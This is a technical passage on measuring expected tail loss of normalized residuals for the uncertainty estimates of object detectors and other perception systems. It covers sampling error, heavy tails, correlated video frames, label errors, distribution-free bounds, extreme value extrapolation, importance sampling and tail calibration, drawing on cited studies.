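A thousand residuals are enough to recognize many imperfect models but not to measure how bad they are. A perfect model would score between roughly 2.6 and 3.2 in 95% of tests, so a score of 5 rules it out. But if the true value is 5.15, the score could easily have been 4 or 6.5. Reducing the standard error to 5% of the true value takes about 900 normal residuals, or about 19,000 that follow the t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

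Lowering the tail level from 0.99 to 0.95 doesn't help much. Fifty of the 1,000 residuals are then in the tail, and the standard error for the same t distribution falls from 1.11 to 0.29. But the excess of the t distribution's ETL over the normal reference also falls, from 2.26 to 0.57, so it is still about two standard errors.

The quantile has the smaller standard error in every row, but the formula for that error requires the density of the residuals at q, which is hard to estimate so far into the tail. The formula for ETL's standard error doesn't need this density. Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, proved that the ETL estimate is approximately normal in large samples even if the density at q is zero or jumps, which can make the estimated quantile behave very irregularly. This matters for a detector whose residuals are either ordinary or very large,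 with very few in between. Their proof assumes that the distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing at q and that the tail has finite variance.

### Tails that are too heavy for the formula

The last condition can fail. In many heavy-tailed distributions, the probability of exceeding a large value x shrinks roughly in proportion to x^(−ν), where ν is called the tail index. For Student's t, ν equals the degrees of freedom. If ν is 2 or less, both V and the variance of the estimate are infinite. If ν is 1 or less, ETL itself is infinite.

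When the tail index is between 1 and 2, ETL is finite and the estimate still converges to it as the test set grows, but slowly. At a tail index of 1.5, halving the typical error takes eight times as many residuals instead of the usual four. A tester may not notice the problem, because V computed from a finite sample is always finite, so the formula still returns a plausible but meaningless standard error.

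Such tails do occur in practice, for example in some of Pernot's materials datasets and probably in the object detectors of Küppers and colleagues. In *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology*, the excess kurtosis of the test errors was above 30 for five of six predicted quantities and reached 275 for one of them. (These errors were not divided by σ. Sample kurtosis is also a shaky number, since a single extreme value can push it up to roughly the size of the sample.)

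Even with a tail index of 3, where the formula applies, 1,000 residuals are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. Most test sets of this size give a value below the true ETL, and a few give one far above it.

### Bias and the 299-point rule

The estimate is also slightly too low on average. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimization formula, ETL is the lowest value of a function F(c), which occurs when c is the true quantile. The sample version of F at the true quantile would equal ETL on average. But the tester doesn't know the true quantile, so the estimate is instead the minimum of the sample version over all c, which can only be the same or lower.

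Manistre and Hancock report that the bias is usually much smaller than the sampling error. For 1,000 residuals, the bias is about −0.02 if the residuals are normal and −0.06 if they follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It grows as the test set shrinks. With 100 residuals, ETL is the largest |r|. For a perfect model this averages about 2.75, while the true value is 2.89. For the t distribution it averages about 4.6, while the true value is 5.15.

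A tester with a small dataset should therefore replace 2.89 with a reference value simulated for the same number of residuals. The simulation requires an assumption about the residuals' distribution, and the reference value can depend on that assumption. Pernot (2024) examined this dependence for other calibration scores in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*. He observes that scores without a predefined reference value are mostly used to compare methods, so people rarely check whether the uncertainties are calibrated.

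A simpler calculation shows when a test set is too small to reach the tail at all. Each independent residual has a 99% chance of being below the true 99% quantile, so the chance that all n are below it is 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence that at least the largest lies beyond the quantile, this must not exceed 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

To bound the 99% quantile with 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 residuals. Engineers call the rule that gives this number Wilks' method, and the French nuclear research organisation CEA includes it in the documentation for its statistics software. Porter writes in *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* that the method has become popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits existing regulation. Paradžik (2026) points out that the required number depends much more on the quantile than on the confidence. Raising the quantile alone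 to 99.9% increases the number to 2,995, whereas raising the confidence alone to 99.9% increases it only to 688.

The smallest test sets of Sicking and colleagues have about 31 to 77 residuals. Even if all the residuals were independent, test sets of these sizes would contain at least one residual from the true worst 1% only 27% to 54% of the time.

A test set with more than 299 residuals can still give an imprecise estimate of expected tail loss (ETL). The largest of 299 residuals is probably beyond the quantile, but the calculation that gives 299 does not limit how far beyond it other residuals may lie.

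### Simulations with financial losses

Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, simulated how precisely banks can estimate the two measures in the Basel rules, value at risk at 99% and expected shortfall (ETL) at 97.5%. They drew losses from Student t distributions, with ten million samples for each setting, and divided every estimate by the true value. The table shows the ranges that contained 99% of the results:

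| Degrees of freedom | Losses in the sample | Value at risk, 99% | Expected shortfall, 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 300 | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.54 to 2.64 |
| 2.5 | 12,500 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.89 to 1.19 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.65 to 2.16 | 0.60 to 2.14 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 0.92 to 1.09 | 0.91 to 1.12 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.69 to 1.85 | 0.66 to 1.73 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 1.08 |

The ranges are lopsided because an estimate can be more than twice the true value but can't be less than zero. Danielsson and Zhou therefore warn against using the standard error alone to measure the uncertainty. They would hardly recommend basing important decisions on samples of 500 or fewer. They found that the large-sample formulas become accurate only with about fifty years of daily data, which corresponds to the sample size of 12,500 in the table.

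Expected shortfall at 97.5% was on average within 1% of the true value, so the downward bias does not appear here. Rounding may have offset it, because the worst 2.5% of 300 losses is 7.5 losses, and averaging only the worst seven would raise the result by about as much as the bias lowers it.

Danielsson and Zhou conclude that value at risk is the better measure in practice because it is estimated more precisely than expected tail loss (ETL) when tails are heavy. The Basel levels, 97.5% for ETL and 99% for value at risk, give ETL an advantage because it averages two and a half times as many losses as lie beyond the 99% quantile. Even so, in their theory value at risk is more precise at those levels when the tail index ν is below 6. At equal levels ETL loses this advantage, and its relative variance is 2(ν − 1)/(ν − 2) times that of the quantile, or four times as large when ν = 3. The revised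 version, Danielsson and Zhou (2017), keeps the conclusion but adds that a bank can easily understate its value at risk without breaking any rule.

The quantile's greater precision is another reason to publish it next to ETL, though not to replace ETL with it.

The relative precision of an ETL estimate depends mainly on the tail index and the number of cases in the tail. ETL at 0.99 from 750 residuals also averages seven or eight cases, so its range should be similar to the range in the table for 300 losses. If the true ETL is 5.15 and the tail index is 3, the estimate could fall anywhere from about 3.1 to 11.

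Overestimates and underestimates of a loss limit do not cancel out when someone acts on them, because an underestimate adds more losses beyond the limit than an equal overestimate removes. Kaji and Kang (2020), in *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error*, simulated 200 daily returns with changing volatility, estimated value at risk from them, and calculated how often the next loss would exceed the estimate. With one common method, a limit meant to be exceeded in 1% of cases was exceeded in 1.53%. A planner with a safety margin based on an estimated quantile would have the same problem. A more accurate estimate of the quantile can also be less safe. At the 5% level, losses exceeded the limit 0.32 percentage points more often than intended with the most accurate method, and 0.15 points more often with a less accurate one.

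### Pernot's tests of calibration scores

Heavy tails also affect scores that use the whole test set. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, studied the mean of r², which should be 1 if the uncertainties are calibrated. The usual test is the bootstrap, which resamples the residuals with replacement thousands of times, keeping the sample size the same, and recomputes the score each time. The spread of these scores gives a confidence interval, and the model passes if the interval contains 1.

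Pernot applied this test to simulated models that were perfectly calibrated by construction, with 5,000 predictions each. When the errors were normal for a given σ, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the correct value about 95% of the time. When the errors followed a Student t distribution, the intervals became unreliable below about six degrees of freedom. At 2.1 degrees of freedom, only 65% contained the correct value. The intervals were too narrow, presumably because most samples lack the rare extreme values that determine the mean.

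The opposite failure occurred on real data, where one of the 33 materials datasets had a huge mean of r² but passed the test because its interval was wide enough to include 1. When Pernot switched to his check based on the share of residuals within 1.96σ, the number of datasets he considered impossible to test reliably fell from 16 to 10. Of the other 23 datasets, 18 passed and five failed.

These results do not apply directly to ETL. Squaring the residuals halves the tail index, so the mean of r² has infinite variance at four degrees of freedom, while ETL has finite variance even at three. But ETL averages only 50 of the 5,000 values. A bootstrap interval for ETL probably also becomes too narrow as the tail index approaches 2, although Pernot did not test this.

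### Frames from the same scene

The analysis so far assumes that residuals are independent, which is rarely true of perception data. Cameras record many frames per second, so a van with an unusual shape may cause nearly the same error in dozens of consecutive frames. Objects in one image also share the same fog, glare and camera alignment. The ten worst residuals out of 1,000 may therefore all come from one van, in which case the tester has observed one failure instead of ten.

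The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For the mean of a score over scenes with m frames each, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same scene. The validation part of nuScenes has 6,019 annotated frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, as *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports, so m is about 40. With a correlation of 0.1, the 6,019 frames are worth about 1,200 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 about 290. If the frames of a scene were perfectly correlated, only 150 would remain, half of what the 299-point rule requires.

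*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) gives an example of software that tracks a vehicle's own position. Small position errors carry over from one laser scan to the next, with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring scans. Treating the scans as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.06 centimetres for the mean error over 1,000 scans, but the correct interval is ±0.83 centimetres. The variance is 179 times larger, so the 1,000 scans contain as much information as five or six independent ones.

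For ETL, the correlation between ordinary residuals matters less than whether the extreme ones occur together. Danielsson and Zhou analysed a similar problem in the ten-day losses that banks sometimes compute for overlapping periods, where one disastrous day appears in ten of the losses. For heavy-tailed losses, this overlap multiplies the variance of the estimated ETL by ten. Similarly, if every gross error of a detector lasts for ten frames, 1,000 residuals give about as much information about ETL as 100 independent ones. The standard error then rises from 0.14 to 0.43 for normal residuals and from 1.1 to 3.5 for the t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

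This also weakens Sicking and colleagues' clearest result, that Wasserstein dropout has a lower ETL on KITTI. If the 127 or so residuals in the tail for the horizontal position were independent and had a tail index of 2.5, each method's ETL would have a standard error of about 9%. If they carried only as much information as a tenth as many independent residuals, the standard error would be about 28%, and the difference between the two methods would be roughly twice its standard error. That is still reasonable evidence, particularly since both detectors processed the same images, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but it is much weaker than one would expect from 12,673 objects.

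### Resampling by scene

The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole scenes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses 2,000 resamples, each containing all the frames from 150 scenes drawn with replacement. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. To compare two methods, it evaluates both on the same resamples and computes the interval for their difference, so that a difficult scene affects both equally. For one long recording, *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* recommends resampling continuous stretches that last longer than the correlation between errors.

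Resampling by scene can widen the interval considerably. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) resamples this way because several of its questions can come from the same scene, and it reports a score of 83.1% with an interval from 78.7% to 87.4%. If all 2,830 questions in the test set counted towards this score, treating them as independent would have given an interval of only about ±1.4 points. In that case, the questions would provide about as much information as 280 independent ones.

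To apply the method to ETL, a tester pools the residuals of the scenes drawn, finds the 99% quantile of this pool, and averages the values beyond it. The tester has to recompute the quantile for each resample, because reusing the original quantile would leave out the second part of the variance formula and, for normal residuals, make the standard error about a third too small.

Resampling by scene also has limits. If all the extreme residuals come from one of 150 scenes, 37% of the resamples omit that scene, while others contain it two or three times. The interval is then appropriately very wide, but its ends depend almost entirely on that scene. No resample can contain a kind of failure that the test set lacks. Scenes may also be related, for example if one car recorded twenty of them on the same rainy afternoon. Resampling by recording day is then safer.

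The interval also describes only the tested network. Retraining it with different random starting weights can change ETL, and estimating this variation requires several trained networks.

### Wrong labels and wrong matches

An extreme residual may come from a wrong label in the test data. A few such labels can have little effect on an average score, but they affect ETL strongly because it averages only the largest residuals. If one label in 1,000 is so wrong that a correct prediction gets |r| = 100, ETL rises from 2.89 to about 12.6. If 1% of the labels are this bad, the whole tail consists of labelling mistakes and ETL no longer measures anything about the detector.

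*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared the original labels of several datasets with checked ones. In KITTI it found missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong object classes, mostly for small objects. Some of the extreme residuals that Sicking and colleagues measured on KITTI may therefore come from label errors. Both of their detectors were scored against the same labels, so a label error would produce a larger |r| for the detector with the smaller σ. The comparison would still reflect the size of σ, but not necessarily how the detectors behave when they fail.

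Labels for 3D detection can contain systematic errors. A rotating laser scanner takes about 100 milliseconds per turn, and a car at 100 km/h moves 2.8 metres in that time. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that annotators fitted each box to an arbitrary set of laser points without considering when the scanner had recorded them. If the points were recorded 50 milliseconds before or after the label's official time, that car's box is off by 1.4 metres. A perfect prediction with a σ of 0.2 metres then has an |r| of 7. The label error is largest for the fastest vehicles, which are also among those where real prediction errors would be most dangerous.

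Wrong matches have the same effect. Suppose two pedestrians are each 40 pixels wide, with their centers 30 pixels apart. The left one has no label, and the detector misses the one on the right. The left pedestrian's box and the right pedestrian's label have an overlap (IoU) of 0.14, so they count as a match under the threshold of 0.1 that Sicking and colleagues used. With a σ of 3 pixels, |r| is 10, although the box is correctly placed. A threshold of 0.5 would prevent this match, but it would also exclude many real gross errors.

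Deleting the most extreme residuals without inspecting them distorts the score. For normal residuals, removing the largest of 1,000 lowers ETL by only about 0.1. For the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it lowers ETL by about 0.7 on average, even though all the residuals are genuine. Discarding the largest residual this way also raises the minimum in the 299-point rule to 473 independent residuals, because the second largest must then lie beyond the quantile.

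Inspecting each case in the tail is better, but it is also biased. A tester who checks only the extreme residuals will correct the labels that make the detector look worse than it is and miss those that make it look better. For example, if the training labels contain the same systematic shift as the test labels, the detector may learn it, and its residuals will be small although its distances are wrong. The check is fairer if the tester also inspects a random sample of ordinary residuals and the annotators draw the new boxes without seeing the detector's output. Publishing ETL before and after the corrections shows how much of the tail came from label errors.

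## Bounds and extrapolation when tail data are scarce

A safety case needs an upper limit that the true ETL is unlikely to exceed. The standard error gives an approximate limit, but only if the test set is large and the tail is not too heavy. A finite limit that holds without these conditions, for every distribution of residuals, exists only if |r| is bounded.

Suppose a method uses any 1,000 residuals to calculate an upper limit on ETL that is meant to be correct in 95% of tests. For the residuals of a perfect model, it typically returns 5. A second detector is identical except that one object in 10,000 has |r| = 1,000. A test on 1,000 objects has a 90% chance of containing none of these failures, in which case the limit is again about 5. The second detector's true ETL is 12.9, so the limit is too low in most tests. A more cautious method that returned 50 would also be too low if the rare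 failures had |r| = 10,000, because the ETL would then be about 103.

*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that no method can give finite confidence intervals for the mean of an arbitrary distribution. The classical version of this result is the Bahadur–Savage theorem, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses to explain why such intervals require bounded values. ETL is a mean over the worst cases, so the same problem arises. More data do not remove it. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) points out that no number of samples can prove that every possible event has already occurred.

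Only the upper limit has this problem, because |r| can't be negative and so a valid lower limit exists without any cap. A test can therefore prove that a detector's ETL is too high, but proving that it is low enough requires another assumption.

The simplest assumption is a cap on |r|, which a tester can sometimes derive from the design of the system and the test. If the detector never reports a σ below 10 centimetres, and the test only matches detections within 2 metres of a labelled object, |r| for a position coordinate cannot exceed 20. However, as with any strict matching rule, this excludes larger errors from ETL, here those above 2 metres. The largest residual in the test set is not a valid cap, because the next one may be larger.

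### A band around the distribution function

With a cap b, a tester can build an upper limit from the empirical distribution function Fₙ(x), the share of the n test residuals with |r| ≤ x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far Fₙ can lie above the true distribution function F. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

F(x) ≥ Fₙ(x) − ε for every x, where ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

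So the test may have missed a share ε of the distribution, and this share could lie anywhere up to the cap. The upper limit on ETL assumes the worst and puts all of it at b. If ε is less than 0.01, the rest of the worst 1% comes from the data:

upper limit = [ε · b + (0.01 − ε) · m] / 0.01

Here m is the mean of the largest residuals that make up a share 0.01 − ε of the test set. If ε is 0.01 or more, the limit is b.

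At 95% confidence and with a cap of 20, a perfect model would get roughly these limits:

| Independent residuals | ε | Share of the worst 1% placed at the cap | Upper limit on ETL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 100% | 20 |
| 15,000 | 0.010 | almost 100% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 39% | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 12% | 5.0 |

With up to about 15,000 residuals, the data have no influence on the result. Even with a million residuals, the limit is still well above the true value of 2.89. These counts refer to independent residuals, which are much scarcer than video frames.

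### Tighter bands in the tail

The DKW band is wider than necessary in the tail because it has the same width everywhere. With 1,000 residuals, it allows for 3.9% of the distribution to lie above the largest residual observed. If 3.9% did lie there, the chance that none of the 1,000 residuals would come from that region would be about one in 10¹⁷.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) replaces the constant width with a separate limit for each rank. When a tester sorts n independent residuals, the share of the distribution below the i-th smallest follows a known probability distribution, whatever the distribution of the residuals. This share varies much less for the highest ranks than for the middle ones, so the limits can be much tighter in the tail. The method chooses the limits so that they all hold at once with 95% confidence. A truncated version ignores the low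 ranks, which don't affect ETL, so it can tighten the other limits further.

A simplified calculation with only two ranks already shows the gain. Take the earlier example in which the largest of 1,000 residuals was 3.6 and the fourth largest 2.9. With 95% confidence, at most 0.37% of the distribution lies above the largest and at most 0.87% above the fourth largest. In the worst case, the worst 1% then consists of 0.37% at the cap, 0.50% at 3.6 and 0.13% at 2.9:

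upper limit = 0.37 × 20 + 0.50 × 3.6 + 0.13 × 2.9 = 9.6

The DKW band needs 100,000 residuals to give the same limit.

Snell and colleagues tested their method on a network that lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. They used 500 photographs to bound the ETL at 0.9 for a loss between 0 and 1. A band of constant width gave an upper limit of 0.971. They were choosing among 500 settings of the network and had to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among those settings, which widened the band to almost the whole worst 10%. Using separate limits for each rank lowered the result to 0.453, and the truncated version lowered it to 0.419. The actual ETL was about 0.21. The truncated limit was never too low in 1,000 repetitions, although the method permits this in 5% of cases, so it was still more cautious than necessary.

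*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this caution by bounding the ETL of a future test set of known size instead of the ETL of the underlying distribution. The n sorted losses from the first dataset divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If the m future losses come independently from the same continuous distribution, every combination of bin counts is equally likely. The method simulates many such combinations, gives each future loss the highest value in its bin, and computes the ETL each time. The 95% quantile of the results is a valid upper bound at 95% confidence.

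Their experiments included the same kind of photographs, with 200 used to set the network's threshold and 500 to test it. The aim was to keep ETL within a permitted value without making the lists longer than necessary. With the truncated method of Snell and colleagues, the actual ETL differed from the permitted value by 0.325 on average, and the average list contained 6.8 kinds of object. The new method reduced these averages to 0.082 and 3.3, and kept ETL within the permitted value in 95.9% of runs. A competing method that relied on large-sample approximations did so in 84.1% of runs, a rate that Shi and colleagues count as a failure.

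With only 1,000 residuals, better methods can't lower the upper limit on ETL at 0.99 by much. Suppose 0.29% of a detector's residuals are at the cap of 20 and the rest are ordinary. Its ETL is about 7.9, but there is a 5.5% chance that none of these failures appear in 1,000 residuals. A method that always returned a limit below 7.9 when no such failures appeared would be wrong more than 5% of the time for this detector. The two-rank calculation gave 9.6, so there is little room for improvement. Lowering the cap or collecting more data would help more.

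### Assumptions about the tail instead of a cap

When residuals have no known cap, a tester can make an assumption about how quickly large ones become rare. In *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019) prove separate results for light and heavy tails.

They call a distribution light-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, as it does for a normal distribution. The probability that the plain estimate of ETL is wrong by more than ε is then at most

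6 · exp(−c n ε² (1 − α)² / (2(s² + q²)))

as long as ε is not too large. Here q is the true quantile at level α, s describes the spread of the distribution, and c is a further constant that depends on the distribution. A tester doesn't know any of the three. If s and c were both 1, the formula would guarantee the ETL of 1,000 normal residuals only to within 27, about 200 times the standard error. The result is useful for proving how fast an estimate converges, but not for setting a limit in practice. (An older result, *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018), has a further drawback for safety. It limits how far the estimate can lie above the true value, while the dangerous mistake is an estimate that is too low.)

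For heavy tails, Prashanth and colleagues assume that the mean of |X|ᵖ is below a known number u, for some p above 1 and at most 2. They also change the estimate. The i-th value in the dataset counts only if it does not exceed

Bᵢ = (u · i / ln(1/δ))^(1/p)

This keeps a single extreme value from dominating the estimate early on, but it works badly for ETL of normalized residuals. With p = 2, u = 1 and δ = 0.05, a residual of 10 counts only if it is about the 300th or later in the dataset, so whether a gross failure affects the result would depend on the order in which the tester stored the data. Setting u close to 1 also assumes that the mean of r² is about right, which the test is partly meant to check.

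The difficulty goes beyond this one method. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) shows that when data have a finite but unknown variance, finding a short, computable confidence interval for an ordinary mean ranges from possible to impossible, depending on the distribution. For models trained to minimize ETL, performance guarantees under heavy tails are still largely an open problem, according to *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026).

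### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory gives up the guarantee and instead estimates the shape of the tail from moderately large residuals, which are more plentiful than extreme ones. Its central theorem states that, for nearly all common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

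The scale β describes the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is. If ξ is 0, the excesses follow an exponential distribution. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, so ξ = 0.5 corresponds to a tail index of 2. ETL is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

The tester chooses u, notes the share p of residuals above it, and fits ξ and β to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. The quantile at level α is then

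VaR = u + (β/ξ) · [(p / (1 − α))^ξ − 1]

Above this quantile, the excesses again follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with the same ξ but a larger scale, β + ξ(VaR − u). The mean of such a distribution is its scale divided by 1 − ξ. Adding this mean to the quantile gives

ETL = (VaR + β − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

Suppose 5% of the residuals have an |r| above u = 2, and the fitted scale is β = 0.6. At a level of 0.99, p / (1 − α) is 5. The result then depends on ξ:

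| Shape ξ | 99% quantile | ETL at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.97 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.24 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.48 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.79 | 10.0 |

From the first row to the last, the quantile rises by about a quarter, while ETL nearly triples. The shape parameter ξ is therefore crucial, but it is hard to estimate. In large samples, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of residuals above the threshold. With 1,000 residuals, k is 50 and the standard error at ξ = 0.3 is 0.18, so a tester who estimates 0.3 can't rule out 0.5.

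Extrapolation is not necessarily more precise than averaging the ten worst residuals. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, derive a formula for the standard error of the extrapolated value. For ξ = 0.3 in this example, it gives 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the plain estimate. The fit uses five times as many residuals, but having to estimate the shape as well removes most of that advantage. The case for extrapolation is stronger at higher tail levels and for heavier tails. At ξ = 0.5, the plain estimate has infinite variance, while the extrapolated ETL of 6.2 has a standard error of about 2.

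A lower threshold leaves more residuals for the fit but may bias the result, because the theorem only describes the far tail. Troop and colleagues estimate this bias from the data and subtract it. They tested the correction at a tail level of 0.998 on simulated data from three families of heavy-tailed distributions. One, the half-t family, is the distribution of |r| when the residuals follow Student's t. In samples of 5,000 to 50,000, the corrected estimate had a smaller typical error than both the plain average and the uncorrected fit, except in a few cases at 5,000.

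Their confidence intervals were less reliable. At a sample size of 50,000, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in most cases, but only 73% of the time in the worst case. The tail of the distribution in that case approaches the generalized Pareto shape very slowly, and a tester who sees only the data may not know this.

A more basic problem for perception is that extrapolation assumes extreme errors continue the pattern of moderate ones. This is plausible if σ is less reliable for some objects than for others, but gross errors can also have a separate cause, such as the software assigning a box to the wrong object. If a test contains none of detector A's rare failures, the fit uses only the tail of a normal distribution and gives about the ETL of a perfect model, however large those failures are.

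Road safety researchers have more experience with extreme value analysis. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, assessed ways to reduce the enormous distances that driver assistance and automated driving systems would have to cover in road tests. They call the method very promising. Other researchers had earlier measured how close vehicles came to colliding in ordinary traffic and extrapolated to actual collisions. Their results agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving than counting collisions, but depended heavily on the chosen measure of closeness and the settings of the analysis.

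Betschinske and colleagues consider the mathematical assumptions the main threat to validity. They could not check these in general because the assumptions depend on the system and its data. They also found no method that could fully replace road tests. ETL uses |r| in place of closeness to a collision, so the measure is already chosen, but the threshold is not. Unlike the extrapolations in the traffic studies, an extrapolated ETL also cannot be checked against accident statistics.

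### Testing more often where failures are likely

Instead of extrapolating from scarce data, a tester can deliberately collect more cases from difficult conditions. The test set then no longer reflects normal driving, and importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each case:

w = frequency in real driving / frequency in the test

To compute ETL, the tester sorts the residuals from largest to smallest, adds up their weights until they reach 1% of the total, and takes the weighted mean of the residuals included.

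Suppose 1% of the objects a vehicle meets are in fog, and the detector fails on one in ten of these, with |r| = 10. All its other residuals are ordinary. A representative test set of 10,000 objects would contain about ten failures, give or take three. If half the objects in the test set were in fog instead, it would contain about 500 failures, and the tester could measure the failure rate in fog to within about 4% of its value.

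Without weights, the worst 1% of this test set consists entirely of failures, and the ETL is 10. An object in fog should have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and any other object 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 500 failures then have a combined weight of 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%, the same share as in normal driving. The weighted ETL is 3.6, which is the correct value.

The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If fog actually affects 2% of objects, ETL is 4.4, and more testing in fog would not reveal the mistake. Real conditions are also much harder to describe than the presence or absence of fog. Betschinske and colleagues note that a test route differs from normal driving in road geometry, weather, traffic and much else, all of which can affect the system, alone or in combination. They found no study that had applied importance sampling to road tests, so they regard its use there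 as hypothetical. One simple exception is that testers can safely leave out conditions in which the system is guaranteed to be inactive.

### Searching for failures

Search algorithms look for failures directly, usually in simulation. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two of them to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, the truck and another vehicle come close to each other during a highway cut-in. At every time step, the researchers added normally distributed noise to the other vehicle's perceived position, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance.

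None of 2,000 simulations with randomly drawn noise produced a collision. The first search method, adaptive stress testing, trains a program by trial and error to choose noise that causes a collision, and rewards it more for choosing more probable noise. The second, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model on the 30% of noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, uses it to generate new sequences, and repeats.

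| Method | Simulations | Share with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

(The table leaves out the training runs, 1,000 simulations for each search method.)

Adaptive stress testing found collisions efficiently, but they tended to follow the same pattern and required noise that was much less likely. The diffusion method found nine collisions, which were more varied and more likely. In four, the truck could no longer brake hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

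The 94.6% describes noise that a program selected to cause crashes, so it does not estimate how often the truck would crash. Estimating that probability from the search would require weighting each collision by the ratio of its noise's probability under the noise model to its probability under the search. The study gives no such estimate. Only the random-noise simulations provide direct evidence about the collision rate. They produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which means, with 95% confidence, that the rate in this scenario is below 0.15% under the assumed noise.

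Warner and colleagues assumed that noise rather than measuring the errors of a real sensor. They treat their noise model as an upper bound and argue that a truck whose sensors meet this specification should be at least as safe as the simulation. But a standard deviation does not limit the tail, so a perception system could meet the specification on average and still make errors of ten standard deviations far more often than under a normal distribution, as the detectors on KITTI did relative to their reported σ. Real errors can also persist from frame to frame, which makes a long run of errors in the same direction much more likely than if the noise were independent.

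The collisions are still useful for deciding what to measure. Warner and colleagues summarized the noise sequences from adaptive stress testing in a few typical patterns, which caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. Errors along the road varied more between patterns than sideways errors did, and had more influence on whether the cut-in succeeded. A tester could look for these patterns in recordings from the real perception system, count how often they occur, and check whether the reported σ was large enough each time.

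## Other ways of checking the tail of an uncertainty estimate

ETL reduces the worst 1% of residuals to one number, so it cannot distinguish between too many large residuals and a few that are far too large. It also describes a whole test set, so a vehicle cannot use it to assess the uncertainty estimate for a particular object ahead. Weather forecasters, navigation engineers and statisticians have developed other checks that address some of these limitations.

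### Tail calibration

A forecast's tail can be wrong because large values occur more or less often than predicted, or because they are larger or smaller than predicted when they do occur. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, check the two separately. Their method needs the full predicted distribution for every case, written as F(y), the predicted probability that the true value Y is at most y. For a high threshold t, a tail-calibrated forecast meets two conditions:

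- Occurrence: the share of cases with Y > t equals the average predicted probability, 1 − F(t).
- Severity: in the cases with Y > t, the values Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Z is the position of the true value within the predicted tail. If too many values of Z lie near 1, the predicted tail is too light. Allen and colleagues require both conditions only in the limit as the threshold t approaches the highest possible value of Y, but a tester has to choose a threshold with enough data above it.

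A forecast can meet one condition and fail the other. A forecast that makes every large value ten times too likely still has the right tail shape, so it fails only the occurrence condition. A detector could also report the right mix of small and large σ but assign them to the wrong objects. Large values would then occur as often as predicted on average, but mostly for objects whose σ is too small, so Z would cluster near 1.

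An example from Allen and colleagues, adapted here to distances, shows how a forecast can be calibrated overall but not in the tail. The true distance of a car is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 30 metres. Half the time the forecast is a uniform distribution from 10 to 30 metres, and half the time it is one from 20 to 40 metres. F(Y) always lies between 0.5 and 1 with the first forecast, and between 0 and 0.5 with the second. When the values are pooled, the errors of the two forecasts cancel and the values spread evenly from 0 to 1, so ECE is 0. If a tester converts them to the equivalent normal residuals, ETL has its ideal value of 2.89. But the true distance exceeds 29 metres in 10% of cases, while the forecasts give this a probability of either 5% or 55%, which averages 30%.

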